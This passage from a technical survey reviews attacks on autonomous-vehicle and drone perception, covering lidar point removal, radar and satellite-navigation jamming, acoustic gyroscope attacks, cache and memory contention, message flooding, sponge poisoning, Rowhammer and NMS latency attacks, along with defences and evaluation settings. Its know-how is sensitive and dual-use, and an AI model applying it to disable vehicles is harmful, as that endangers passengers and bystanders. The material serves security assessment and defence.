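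They also propose changes to the camera's image processing that recognise the effects of an attack. On recorded images, the changes reduced the accuracy loss from 50% to 4%. In their outdoor tests, the changes removed every false shape caused by recalibration or flare.

### Lidar jamming and missing returns

A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return, which is about 0.67 microseconds for a car 100 metres away. The receiver must be sensitive enough to detect the faint reflected pulse, so a stronger laser at the same wavelength can saturate it.

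An attacker can also hide real objects from a lidar without saturating the sensor. A lidar usually keeps only one or a few echoes for each direction, often the strongest. If the attacker's pulse is stronger than the real echo, the lidar records a false distance instead. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues exploited this in *You Can't See Me* (2023) by placing the false points so close to the sensor that the driving software discarded them as noise. The attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%.

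Newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't predict when the next pulse will leave and has difficulty placing a false point at a chosen distance. But Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024) and found that randomisation doesn't reliably stop an attacker from hiding a real object. The attacker can send pulses so rapidly that some arrive before the object's echo, whatever the lidar's timing. The false points scatter at random distances, but the object still disappears from the lidar's data.

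Some newer lidars also give their pulses a recognisable pattern and reject echoes that don't carry it. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025), Sato and colleagues adapted the removal attack to these lidars by using knowledge of when they scan each direction. Their system found and followed the sensor on an approaching car and attacked it from up to 110 metres away. With the car at 60 km/h, they removed objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the car reached its braking distance of 20 metres.

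This evidence is much stronger than that for either projector attack because it covers both speed and distance. The attack also needs far more equipment than shining a light at a camera, because the laser has to stay on a small moving sensor. It counts as sensor denial only if the attacker removes everything the sensor would detect in one direction.

A mirror can remove lidar returns without any electronics. It reflects the laser pulse away from the lidar, so the lidar receives either no echo or an echo from whatever the mirror faces, which gives the wrong distance. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) presents such mirrors as a cheap alternative to laser equipment and specially made objects. Randomised timing is unlikely to help, because the mirror reflects the lidar's own pulses.

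### Radar interference

An automotive radar transmits a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, then compares each echo with the wave it is sending. This comparison gives the radar an object's distance and speed (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026, *SoK*). A jammer transmits in the same band and raises the background noise until the radar can no longer pick out the echoes.

A weak transmitter can jam a radar and hide a distant car because the jammer's signal travels only one way. The radar's signal weakens on the way to the car and again on the way back, so doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth, whereas doubling the jammer's distance cuts its signal only to a quarter. Nearby objects produce stronger echoes and are harder to hide.

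In 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu jammed the radar on a stationary Tesla Model S, and the car ahead disappeared from the driver's display. The test shows that jamming can hide a real object from a production vehicle, but not how long a jammer could stay within the radar's beam if the car were moving.

Newer radars can change their frequency or timing from one sweep to the next, and recognise and discard the parts of a signal that contain interference. Radars with more antennas separate directions better, so a jammer on one side of the road hides less of what is on the other side. Radars need these features even without attackers, because more and more cars transmit in the same band. A jammer that covers the whole band continuously is still difficult to filter out, but its noise is easy to detect.

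### Sound and a drone's gyroscope

A drone's gyroscope measures how fast the aircraft is turning, and the flight controller uses its readings to keep the drone level. Inside the gyroscope chip, a tiny mass vibrates in one direction. When the drone turns, the mass also moves sideways, and the chip measures that movement. Sound at the right pitch can also shake the mass sideways, causing the controller to correct for a rotation that isn't happening.

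In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues played sounds at 15 gyroscope models, and 7 responded. They then tested two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, while the other kept flying. Whether sound can bring down a drone with a vulnerable gyroscope therefore also depends on its frame, software and other sensors.

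Range is the main obstacle to attacking a drone with sound. Son and colleagues mounted the speaker on the drone. Sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so moving a speaker from 10 cm to about 13 metres away reduces the sound level at the drone by 42 decibels. To compensate, the attacker would need roughly 16,000 times the power or a way to focus the sound. If the sound were focused, the drone would also have to stay within the beam.

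To resist sound attacks, manufacturers can choose gyroscopes that are disturbed only by pitches too high to travel far, or ones with two masses moving in opposite directions, so that vibration affecting both cancels out. Padding and an enclosure weaken the sound before it reaches the chip. Using two different gyroscope models also helps, because the same pitch is unlikely to disturb both.

### Jammed satellite navigation

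Satellite navigation signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise. The receiver can recover them only because it has a copy of the code that each satellite transmits. A small transmitter nearby can easily drown them out, and the attacker doesn't need to imitate the signal or know anything about the vehicle.

In October 2018, 46 drones fell during a light show over Victoria Harbour in Hong Kong, and the city's tourism board blamed jamming. The drones crashed because they could no longer determine their position, since cameras and detectors play little part in such a display.

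Receivers that use several frequency bands can keep working when a jammer covers only one of them. An antenna array can give more protection by reducing its sensitivity in the direction of the jammer, but it adds size, weight and cost, which matter more on a small drone than on a car. As Khan and colleagues note, motion sensors can keep estimating either vehicle's position for a while after the signal is lost, and a car can also match its surroundings to a stored map. A drone over water or uniform fields has less to match, so it may lose track of its position sooner.

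### Blinding compared with overload

The table compares shining a strong light at a camera with projecting a pattern that overloads the software that processes its images. The judgements apply to an attacker at the roadside.

| | Blinding the camera | Projecting an overload |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Almost none | Computing patterns for a known detector |
| Equipment | A strong light, or something to cover the lens | A projector, and for DetStorm a camera and laptop |
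| Position | In line with the lens, or within reach of it | Facing large, fairly dark surfaces that the camera can see |
| Visibility to people | A bright beam is obvious, a covered lens less so | Large bright patterns on walls or vehicles |
| Ease of detection | Easy, because frames turn white, black or featureless | Easy if the vehicle checks the age of its results, harder if it checks only the images |
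| Duration | While the beam stays on the lens, or until someone removes the cover | While the surfaces stay in view, plus the time the tracker takes to recover |

A projected overload attack has no clear advantage in stealth. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to make their patterns inconspicuous, and anyone nearby would see the patterns flicker across the wall.

Covering the camera remains an easier way to strand a vehicle, and jamming satellite navigation is an easier way to bring down a drone.

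The choice between blinding and overloading is less obvious for an attacker who wants a crash, because a car that recognises a blinded camera may stop, while an overloaded one may keep driving on old results. Blinding one of eight cameras also leaves seven working, whereas a pattern in front of one camera could delay the results from all eight if they share a processor. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Muller and colleagues tested a vehicle with several cameras, so this risk is plausible but unmeasured.

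Even this attacker would have to find out which detector the car uses, choose a dim place with enough wall to project onto, and rely on the car not checking how old its detection results are. Removing the obstacle from the lidar data or hiding a pedestrian from a thermal camera may cause the same crash, and researchers have shown both on moving vehicles. At present, projected overload makes most sense against a slow vehicle that relies on cameras, runs a publicly available detector, and has a good check for blinded cameras but none for delayed results.

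## What can an attacker do from inside the vehicle's computer?

A program on the vehicle's computer can slow perception by making heavy use of hardware that perception also needs, without changing the image or the model. Operating systems are good at stopping one program from reading another's data, but they usually do much less to stop one program from delaying another's access to memory.

### Why a separate core is not enough

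A robotics computer has several processor cores, and its designers can reserve some for perception. Each core has a small cache, a fast memory for recently used data. All the cores share the main memory and, on many chips, a larger cache. On embedded chips such as Nvidia's Jetson series, the graphics processor uses the main memory too.

Giving each program its own part of the shared cache stops programs from pushing out each other's data, but they can still block each other. When a core requests data that isn't in the cache, the cache stores the request in a small buffer while it waits for main memory. Another buffer holds changed data on its way back to main memory. If either buffer fills up, the cache blocks requests from every core, as Bechtel and Yun (2019) explain in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*. A request that normally takes a few clock cycles can then take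 hundreds, even if the data is already in the cache.

Main memory has a similar bottleneck. It has many banks that work in parallel, but each bank can have only one row of data open at a time, and opening a new row takes roughly 60 ns. If every request needs a different row of the same bank, the memory delivers only 64 bytes every 60 ns, or 1.07 GB/s. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor et al., 2026) measured 1.04 GB/s for this access pattern on a Jetson AGX Orin, whose peak memory bandwidth is 204.8 GB/s. An attacker could therefore jam one bank with about a two-hundredth of the peak traffic.

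Ordinary work on the graphics processor also slows memory access for everything else. *Ripple* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's GB10 chip, the main processor's average memory access time rose from 126 to 284 ns while the graphics processor streamed data. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) describes robot-control models whose output fell from about 30 results a second to between 6 and 12 under realistic sensor load, because of memory contention alone.

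Programs also compete for the graphics processor. According to *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025), the time spent launching graphics work and resuming paused threads grows with the number of vision programs. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reports that a malicious program can do far more damage on some data-centre hardware, slowing another program by a factor of up to 1,221 on an Nvidia A100. The slowdown was much smaller on the older V100, so the result may not apply to the graphics processors in vehicles.

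All these parts also share one power supply and one cooling system. If the chip reaches its power or temperature limit, it lowers its clock speed, which slows every program. A program doing pointless calculations could push it to that limit, and the chip may stay hot for a while after the program stops. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026), which studies ordinary programs running side by side, repeats its Jetson Orin Nano tests on the larger AGX Orin so that power is not the limiting factor. There seem to be no published tests of deliberately overheating the chip to attack a vehicle's perception.

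### One localisation task under attack

In *Analysis and Mitigation of Shared Resource Contention on Heterogeneous Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2023) tested the visual localisation program OV²SLAM on a Jetson Nano. The program estimates a camera's position from its images while building a 3D map of the surroundings. They gave it images that a small drone had recorded in a machine hall. A new frame arrived every 50 ms, which was also the deadline for processing each frame.

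The program's front end estimates the camera's position in every frame and selects some frames for a mapping thread, which adds 3D points to the map. An optimisation thread then refines the position estimates. Bechtel and Yun reserved half of the shared cache for the program and gave it real-time priority on two of the four cores, so it could immediately interrupt any attacker on those cores. When the program ran alone, its median position error was 3 cm.

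They then started low-priority attack programs on all four cores. The shared cache, like main memory, has several banks, and the attackers sent many requests at once to a single bank. The delay spread through the localisation program as follows:

1. The attackers' requests formed a queue at the bank.
2. The localisation program's requests to that bank had to wait, even when the data was in its own part of the cache.
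3. The front end slowed only slightly, but mapping and optimisation took much longer.
4. New map points and corrections arrived late, so the position estimates drifted.

The median position error rose to more than 1.9 m, 55 times its normal value, and the worst exceeded 4 m. Bechtel and Yun note that an error of about 0.3 m could cause a crash in this setting. A monitor that timed only the front end might have detected little, because the delays in the other threads mainly caused position errors.

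An ordinary neural network also caused serious errors. Bechtel and Yun used the graphics processor to run a network that estimates the direction of a driver's head. With no attackers present, the localisation program's median position error rose to over 0.8 m, although the program still processed more than 97% of its frames. When the network and the attackers ran together, the program processed only about 26% of its frames and could not produce a complete path.

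The images were recorded, so the position errors never affected a real flight. The Jetson Nano is also old and fairly weak, but a faster computer would not necessarily be safer. Sullivan, Manley and colleagues (2024), in *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems*, found that faster processors tend to have larger worst-case slowdowns from this kind of attack, because they have more performance to lose.

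### Slowdowns on other computers

The table gives the largest slowdowns from several tests in which the attacker and the victim ran on separate cores.

| Computer | Program under attack | Running time compared with normal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Test program that reads from the shared cache | 346× | Bechtel and Yun, 2019 |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Vision benchmark | 81× | Bechtel and Yun, 2019 |
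| Odroid C2 | Vision benchmark | 32× | Bechtel and Yun, 2019 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | Test program that uses one cache bank | 8.7× | Sullivan and colleagues, 2024 |
| BeagleV Ahead | Test program that uses one cache bank | 3.5× | Sullivan and colleagues, 2024 |

On the Raspberry Pi 3, the attackers wrote large amounts of data to memory. Giving the test program its own part of the cache cut its cache miss rate from 20% to 0.3%, but the program remained about as slow. Small embedded benchmarks that mostly fitted in a core's private cache took at most 5.4 times as long as normal. Image processing handles more data, so perception is probably more exposed than a simple control loop. *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (Bechtel and Yun, 2020) later reported slowdowns of up to 111 times on a Raspberry Pi 4 and an Odroid XU4.

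A newer attack on main memory uses very little bandwidth. A memory controller usually postpones writes, but when too many build up, it has to clear them before serving more reads. If the writes all need different rows of one bank, clearing them takes a long time, and programs whose data is in other banks have to wait too. *SBA* (Mamandipoor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) slowed memory-heavy programs by a factor of more than 1,000 this way, with less than 1 GB/s of traffic. A monitor that flags programs for high bandwidth use would probably miss the attack.

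Their attacker needs no special privileges, but they tested the attack only on Intel and AMD desktops and servers. They note that earlier attacks of this type on embedded ARM processors required full system privileges or a map of which addresses belong to which memory banks, so it is uncertain whether an ordinary program could jam main memory this effectively on a vehicle's computer. Attacking a cache bank can be easier, because on the Raspberry Pi 4 an ordinary program can control which cache bank it uses.

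### A drone crashed from inside a container

None of these tests involved a moving vehicle, but *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a quadcopter in flight, controlled by a Raspberry Pi 3. Their system, ContainerDrone, runs complex software from outside suppliers in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. A simpler safety controller runs outside the container and can take over if the complex software fails.

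The container had one of the four cores to itself and could not use the others. While the drone hovered, Chen and colleagues started a program in the container that accessed memory as fast as it could. The drone drifted away immediately and soon crashed. When they repeated the test with a limit on the container's memory traffic, the drone wobbled briefly and then recovered.

This is the clearest evidence that contention alone can bring down an aircraft, although the demonstration did not include many repeated trials. It also concerns flight control more than perception, because a motion-capture system in the room supplied the drone's position. A drone that located itself using its own camera images would need much more memory traffic, which would give an attacker more to disrupt.

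### Flooding the message layer

Many robots run on ROS 2, an open-source framework in which separate programs exchange messages. A camera program publishes images under a named topic, and any program that needs the images subscribes to that topic. A software layer called the Data Distribution Service (DDS) delivers the messages.

A malicious program can flood this layer with more messages than the receivers can handle. Suppose a detector needs 10 ms to receive and unpack each image, and the camera sends 30 images a second. Receiving and unpacking them takes 0.3 seconds of processing time every second. If an attacker publishes another 200 images a second on the same topic, the detector needs 2.3 seconds of processing time every second, so it must discard images or fall further and further behind.

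Flaws in the delivery software can make flooding easier. The *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) lists three vulnerabilities found in 2021, each in a different version of DDS, that let an attacker flood devices with unwanted traffic by sending a specially crafted packet. All three have a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

Measurements of message floods against ROS 2 perception are hard to find. The closest example is another ContainerDrone test, which used a different message system. A program in the container continuously sent packets to the flight software, and the drone began to fly in widening circles. It recovered after a monitor shut down the part of the software receiving the packets and switched to the safety controller.

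The first version of ROS had no authentication, so anyone on the robot's network could send messages. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) explains that ROS 2 offers encryption, authentication and control over which programs may use each topic. If a manufacturer switches these on, neither a stranger nor an entertainment app can publish false images on the camera's topic.

Authentication does not limit how much a trusted program sends. If an attacker takes over the camera program, the messages it floods the receiver with will carry valid credentials. Even messages without valid credentials take the receiver some time to check and reject. An attacker may also steal credentials before the robot is in use, and a 2025 demonstration used altered copies of the ROS 2 security tools to do this.

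*Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar, 2019) points out that DDS security assumes that the operating system is secure. Authentication also has no effect on a program that floods the cache, because the program sends no messages.

### Models trained or edited to run slowly

An attacker who can interfere with training can make a model use more energy on every image, an attack called sponge poisoning. Like sponge examples, it leaves the chip fewer zeros to skip. In one study described in a survey by Gu and colleagues, an attacker who controlled 5 to 15% of the training updates raised energy use by up to about 57%, while accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of normal. The study measured energy use on a simulated chip that skips zeros, not on an ordinary graphics processor.

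If a drone's image classifier used a tenth of the drone's power, even a 57% increase in the classifier's energy use would shorten a 30-minute flight by only about a minute and a half. A small battery-powered sensor that uses most of its energy to run its model would lose a much larger share of its running time.

SkipSponge alters a trained model directly and needs less than 1% of the training data. It raises energy use less, by 1.4 to 13.1%, but it also changes the model less and is harder to remove with standard defences.

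Poisoned training can also leave a backdoor that slows the model only when a chosen trigger appears. Gu and colleagues cite a detector that spends longer on non-maximum suppression when the trigger appears but stays accurate on clean images.

### Flipped bits

An attacker can also use a technique called Rowhammer to alter a model after the computer has loaded it, without writing to the model's memory directly. Memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, and repeatedly accessing the same rows can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some bits flip.

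Gu and colleagues report a Rowhammer attack that flipped 31 bits in an object detector's parameters, affecting non-maximum suppression. It increased latency by up to 71.6 ms, or 20.4 times. The factor is large because the normal time must have been only about 3.5 ms, but a 71.6 ms delay is still longer than two camera frames.

Flipping the right 31 bits is difficult because the attacker can't freely choose which bits flip. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) tested real memory chips and concluded that expecting several chosen flips within one page, a small block of memory, is unrealistic. Attacks that needed only one flip per page worked much better. The number of flips also varies with the hardware, and *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

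An attacker who can flip chosen bits can also do worse than slow the detector. *Aegis* (2023) describes attacks that use bit flips to make a model give wrong answers whenever a trigger appears, but keep its normal accuracy on ordinary images. *BridgeHammer* (2026) presents an attack of this kind through memory shared by the main processor and an integrated graphics processor. Jetson boards also share memory this way. According to *ObfusBFA* (2025), flipping a single bit in a shared software library can corrupt every neural network that uses the library. An attacker who wants to cause a crash would probably prefer one of these attacks to slowing the detector.

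### What a third-party app could gain

Most of the attacks from inside the computer require access that already allows something worse:

| Attack | Access it requires | What else that access could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding the cache or memory | An ordinary program on the same chip | Little, if the operating system isolates programs properly |
| Flooding the message layer | An unprotected network, or a program with valid credentials | False sensor data or commands, depending on the program's permissions |
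| Sponge poisoning or a slowdown backdoor | Influence over training | A backdoor that hides pedestrians |
| Editing the model file | Permission to change the file | Deleting or replacing the model |
| Flipping bits | A program on a computer with vulnerable memory | Wrong answers, or failure of every neural network |

An intruder with administrator rights has even less reason to flood the cache, because they could simply stop the perception software.

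An attacker may control only a low-privilege program, such as a parking app installed by a driver or a customer's mapping software added by a drone operator. The operating system stops the program from reading camera frames, changing the detector or sending steering commands, but it may not limit how heavily the program uses the shared cache and memory. Contention for these resources therefore gives the attacker a way to disrupt driving or flight that they would not otherwise have. Bechtel and Yun use the example of a downloaded third-party app in a car. On vulnerable memory, the same app might also use Rowhammer to break out of its isolation.

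The attacker still has to get the program onto the vehicle. Chen and colleagues assume that malicious code arrives in an update to software that was safe when the operator installed it. The program must also run on the same chip as perception or flight control. A car that keeps its apps on a separate entertainment computer avoids this attack, but a small drone may have only one computer for everything.

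## Which deployment choices decide whether a slowdown matters?

A slowdown causes a missed deadline only if it adds more time than the system has to spare. Most papers on latency attacks report how many times slower an attack makes one stage or one program on one computer. The risk to a vehicle also depends on how long the stage normally takes, how much slack the pipeline has, and a few settings that developers usually chose without considering attackers.

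### How much slower must one stage become?

Suppose the stages run one after another and normally take a total time T. One stage takes a share f of that time, or fT, and the others take (1 − f)T. An attack that makes this stage A times slower raises its time to AfT and leaves the others unchanged. The new total is

(1 − f)T + AfT = T[1 + f(A − 1)]

so the whole pipeline slows by a factor of 1 + f(A − 1). It misses a deadline D only if the new total exceeds D, which means

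A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

A large slowdown factor is less alarming when the attacked stage is normally very quick. If a pipeline normally needs 40 ms and has a deadline of 100 ms, an attack must add more than 60 ms to make it miss the deadline. If tracking normally takes 30% of the pipeline's time, or 12 ms, it must take more than 6 times as long to add that much. If tracking normally takes 5%, or 2 ms, it must take more than 31 times as long.

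The share f can mislead on its own. Suppose the pipeline consists of a 28 ms detector and a 12 ms tracker, and a developer halves the detector's time to 14 ms. The tracker's share of the total rises from 30% to 46%, but the slack also grows from 60 to 74 ms, so the tracker can take about 7 times as long before the pipeline is late.

SlowTrack's published averages allow a rough check of the formula. The attack added 453.8 times the tracking stage's normal time to that stage, and 28.4 times the whole pipeline's normal time to the pipeline. These figures correspond to A − 1 and f(A − 1), so f, tracking's share of normal pipeline time, is 28.4/453.8, or about 6%. Reading the figures as total time instead of added time also gives about 6%. This is only a rough estimate, because the averages cover four combinations of detector and tracker, and tracking's share must have differed among them.

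Tracking took a similar share of the pipeline's normal time in a later SlowTrack test on a Jetson AGX Orin. The attack raised tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 ms, and Gu and colleagues report an added delay of 3.48 times the pipeline's normal time. That implies the pipeline normally took about 39 ms, with tracking accounting for 8%. The pipeline could have met a 50 ms deadline with tracking about 4 times slower, but the attack made tracking 43 times slower and every frame was late.

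An average frame is a poor choice for T because an attacker can wait until the pipeline is already running slowly. If other programs have slowed the pipeline from 40 ms to 70 ms, only 30 ms of slack remains, and an attacker can use it up by making a 12 ms stage take 3.5 times as long.

### When stages run at the same time

Stages that run in parallel can hide some of the delay. Suppose the camera branch takes 40 ms, the lidar branch takes 70 ms, and fusion waits for both. An attack can add 30 ms to the camera branch without delaying fusion, but each additional millisecond delays fusion by a millisecond. Engineers call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, and only delay on that path makes the final result late. The 30 ms allowance may shrink if both branches use the same graphics processor, because extra camera work can then slow the lidar branch too.

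Many systems also work on several frames at once, with the detector starting on a new frame while the tracker finishes the previous one. Each frame still passes through every stage, so the formula still gives its delay, but each stage must also keep up with the camera. If an attack raises the tracker's time from 12 ms to 40 ms, a frame takes 68 ms in total, within the 100 ms deadline. But a new frame arrives every 33 ms, so the tracker falls another 7 ms behind each time. If the system queues frames, the sixth one misses the deadline.

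In this example, the tracker can become only about 2.8 times slower before a queue starts to build, compared with 6 times for a single frame. Dropping frames instead of queueing them would limit the delay but give the tracker less information about how objects are moving.

### From a slow stage to a failed system

Gu and colleagues' survey lists six conditions that determine whether extra computation in a model makes the system around it fail. One is the slowed stage's share of the critical path. An attacker can sometimes choose that share, as AESOP did by sending work through several models along the route that required the most computation.

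The limit on how much work a stage can do matters just as much. A detector can produce only so many candidates, and a planner that writes text stops at its token limit. If a stage must become 6 times slower to cause a missed deadline but can become at most 4 times slower, no attack pattern can make the pipeline late through that stage alone. In the TrackFlood tests by Gu and colleagues, doubling the pattern's strength from 16 to 32 levels raised YOLO26's output only from 88.3 to 98.2 detections per frame, and the slowdown with ByteTrack barely changed, from 3.08 to 3.10 times. With YOLOv10, the same doubling raised detections from 65.1 to 238.1 per frame, and the slowdown kept growing.

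Developers often leave output limits far above what normal use requires. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 of which allowed 500 to 600 tokens of output, much more than a typical translation needs.

If the system already has a cap or time limit, an attack that reaches it causes missing or incomplete results instead of further delay. Software that abandons tracking after 50 ms can't delay the planner longer than that, but the planner gets no new tracks for that frame. Response times alone would make such a system look unaffected, so an evaluation also has to count the results the system dropped or cut short.

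False tracks can accumulate and turn a brief attack into a longer failure. SlowTrack still worked against ByteTrack when the detector could report at most 500 objects a frame, because false tracks built up over many frames. Trackers usually count the life of an unmatched track in processed frames, so a 30-frame limit lasts one second at 30 frames a second but five seconds at 6 frames a second.

Queued frames also take time to clear after an attack ends. Suppose 20 frames are waiting, each takes 25 ms to process, and a new one arrives every 33 ms. The waiting frames need half a second of processing, but new frames take up about three quarters of the available time, so the queue takes about two seconds to clear.

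Sharing hardware spreads a slowdown to programs the attacker never targeted. GateDrain, the attack on a shared image server, raised demand by a factor of only 2.16, but ordinary users' slowest requests were delayed far more because the server was already near capacity. Something similar could happen inside a vehicle. The TrackFlood tests ran detection on the graphics processor and tracking on the main processor. If planning used the same cores as tracking, phantom objects might delay planning even if tracking met its own deadline.

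The harm from a missed deadline depends on the vehicle's fallback. If the vehicle stops safely when results are late, the delay ends the passengers' trip, but if it keeps driving on old results, the same delay may cause a collision.

Several of these conditions rest on one or two studies, and the evidence on sharing comes mostly from online services. The list is still more useful than a ranking by slowdown because, as Gu and colleagues point out, one system may become five times slower and still meet its deadline, while another may miss its deadline after slowing by half.

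### EVADE's tests of NMS attacks

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit present EVADE, a framework for testing whether attacks still work under realistic conditions. They apply it to four attacks with public code: Daedalus, Overload, *Phantom Sponges* and *Beyond PhantomSponges*. They conclude that the attacks did not produce the claimed delays and are "just fantasy" in their current form.

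According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the tests covered seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three file formats and three image collections. Monteuuis and his co-authors generated 114 sets of attacked images and tried three defences, all of which succeeded on the measure they used.

The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker would need to know exactly which model the vehicle runs. The fixed patterns from *Phantom Sponges* and *Beyond PhantomSponges* also failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed driving scenes. A pattern computed on recordings from one city might therefore fail in another city or with a different camera.

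DetStorm's patterns were just as specific to one model, but an attacker may still be able to make one pattern that works against a few likely models, as *Phantom Sponges* did.

Converting a model for use in a vehicle offered little protection. Developers often export a trained model to another file format so that it runs efficiently on a particular chip, and all four attacks still worked after that change. Overload also worked on models quantised to 8-bit numbers, which store the models' values less precisely to save memory and time.

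Monteuuis and his co-authors fed artificial boxes to NMS on each platform, measured how its running time grew with the number of boxes, and compared the results with time budgets of 100 to 500 ms. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, it would have exceeded those budgets only with more boxes than the detectors could produce.

NMS on the main processor was much slower. An attack could push it to 2 seconds with YOLOv5, but it stayed under 500 ms with YOLOv8. A vehicle may have this weakness even if its neural network runs on fast hardware, because some specialised chips run only the network and leave NMS to the main processor.

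The two versions differ because YOLOv5 can produce about 25,000 candidates and YOLOv8 about 8,000. Both divide an image of the usual 640 by 640 pixels into 8,400 positions, but YOLOv5 predicts three boxes at each position and YOLOv8 predicts one.

The common Ultralytics software accepts up to 30,000 candidates, but neither model can produce that many at this image size, so the limit doesn't help.

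However, YOLOv8's advantage depends on the image size. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of positions, so YOLOv8 could produce 33,600 candidates and YOLOv5 about 100,000. The software's cap would then reduce both to 30,000, and YOLOv8 would have no advantage in the worst case. A drone that looks for small objects from high up might well use images this large.

### Why the number of output boxes says little about NMS work

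EVADE measures an attack mainly by the number of boxes that leave NMS. It uses a count instead of a running time because counts are easier to reproduce on other hardware. Reproducibility is a reasonable aim, but a count taken after NMS doesn't measure how much work NMS did.

The usual limit of 300 output boxes applies only after NMS has finished. Suppose NMS receives 400 well-separated boxes from one image and 20,000 from another. The software reports 300 boxes for each image, but NMS makes about 80,000 comparisons for the first and about 200 million for the second.

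The output count can also be low when NMS has done a lot of work. If thousands of phantoms overlap, NMS may discard nearly all of them, but only after comparing them. A low output count is therefore weak evidence that an attack failed to slow NMS or that a defence made it faster. Gu and colleagues argue that the relevant count is the number of candidates entering NMS.

The output count does affect the tracker. In EVADE, Monteuuis and his co-authors note that the original tests of the four attacks raised the output limit from the default of 300 to 30,000, which they consider unrealistic for most uses. At the default limit, the tracker receives at most 300 boxes from each frame.

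### How could Overload take 200 ms on a Jetson NX?

EVADE's timing tests appear to conflict with the Overload results. In Overload, Chen and colleagues measured a median of 217.8 ms for attacked images on a Jetson NX, more than double a 100 ms budget. YOLOv5s produced about 24,000 candidates in those tests, which is within the model's ceiling. The table compares the two sets of tests.

| | Overload on the Jetson NX | EVADE's timing tests | Could it explain the conflict? |
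|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | YOLOv5s | YOLO models including YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 | Not for YOLOv5, which both cover |
| Candidates | About 24,000 | At most about 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8 | Not for YOLOv5 |
| Device | A small robotics computer | Seven platforms | Yes, if all seven had faster graphics processors |
| NMS implementation | Calculates the overlaps between pairs of boxes | Separate results for graphics and main processors | Yes, if some of Overload's NMS work ran on the main processor |
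| What was timed | Network and NMS together, on attacked images | NMS alone, on artificial boxes | Only slightly |

Overload's total is 217.8 ms, and the network accounts for only about 16 ms of it, so including the network makes little difference. The time budget matters more, since 217.8 ms exceeds a 100 ms budget but fits within a 500 ms one.

The device is a likely explanation. On larger graphics processors, Overload, Groundswell and *Phantom Sponges* all stayed well under 100 ms, consistent with EVADE. Chen and colleagues also describe NMS time as negligible on high-end graphics processors but critical on edge devices.

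The NMS software may also account for some of the gap. *Can't Slow me Down* traces part of the NMS bottleneck to heavy data transfer between the GPU and CPU, which earlier papers had not discussed. Some NMS software calculates the overlaps between boxes on the GPU, then copies them to the CPU to choose the surviving boxes. At one bit per ordered pair, the overlaps for 24,000 boxes take up 72 MB. A timing test that leaves out this transfer would make NMS look faster than it is in the vehicle.

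Both results can therefore be correct for their own hardware and software, and a newer detector would remove most of the conflict between them. If the added time grows with the square of the number of boxes, 8,000 candidates would add about 22 ms on the Jetson NX instead of about 200 ms. With a network as fast as YOLOv5s, the total would be about 39 ms, which is well within a 100 ms budget but too slow to keep up with a camera that delivers a frame every 33 ms.

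DetStorm is harder to reconcile with EVADE. Its attacked frames took an average of 1.79 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, and NMS accounted for 41% of the time in those experiments. If that share held on this card, NMS alone took about 0.7 seconds, which exceeds even a 500 ms budget. EVADE left DetStorm out because its code was not public, and argues that DetStorm has the same weaknesses as *Phantom Sponges*. The missing comparison is surprising because Monteuuis and Petit also co-wrote the DetStorm paper.

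An attack on NMS alone probably won't make most vehicles exceed a 100 ms budget if they use a recent YOLO model, images of the usual size and a capable graphics processor for NMS. EVADE's evidence doesn't cover trackers, lidar detectors or cooperative perception. For an older model on a small computer, the Overload measurements are the better guide.

An assessor can measure how long NMS can take on a particular vehicle without building an attack. The test runs NMS on the vehicle's own computer, with as many artificial boxes as the detector could produce. The boxes should be small and well separated, and the measured time should include any copying between processors.

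### Settings to record

Many of the disagreements above come from missing details. Gu and colleagues report that the original NMS papers left out the image size, the confidence threshold, the cap on candidates and the NMS implementation. An assessor should record these and several other settings:

| Setting | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Detector version, model size and image size | They set the maximum number of candidates, and an attack on one model may fail on another |
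| Confidence threshold | It decides how many candidates reach NMS |
| Caps before and after NMS | The cap before NMS limits its work, and the cap after it limits what the tracker receives |
| NMS software and the processor it uses | The same boxes can take milliseconds or seconds |
| Tracker type, track lifetime and any extra networks | They decide how work builds up and how much each false object costs |
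| Computer, power mode and other programs running | They determine how much processing time is available |
| Normal time of each stage, including slow frames | The formula needs both the stage's time and the total |
| Deadlines, frame rate, and whether late frames queue or drop | They determine the slack and whether a backlog can form |
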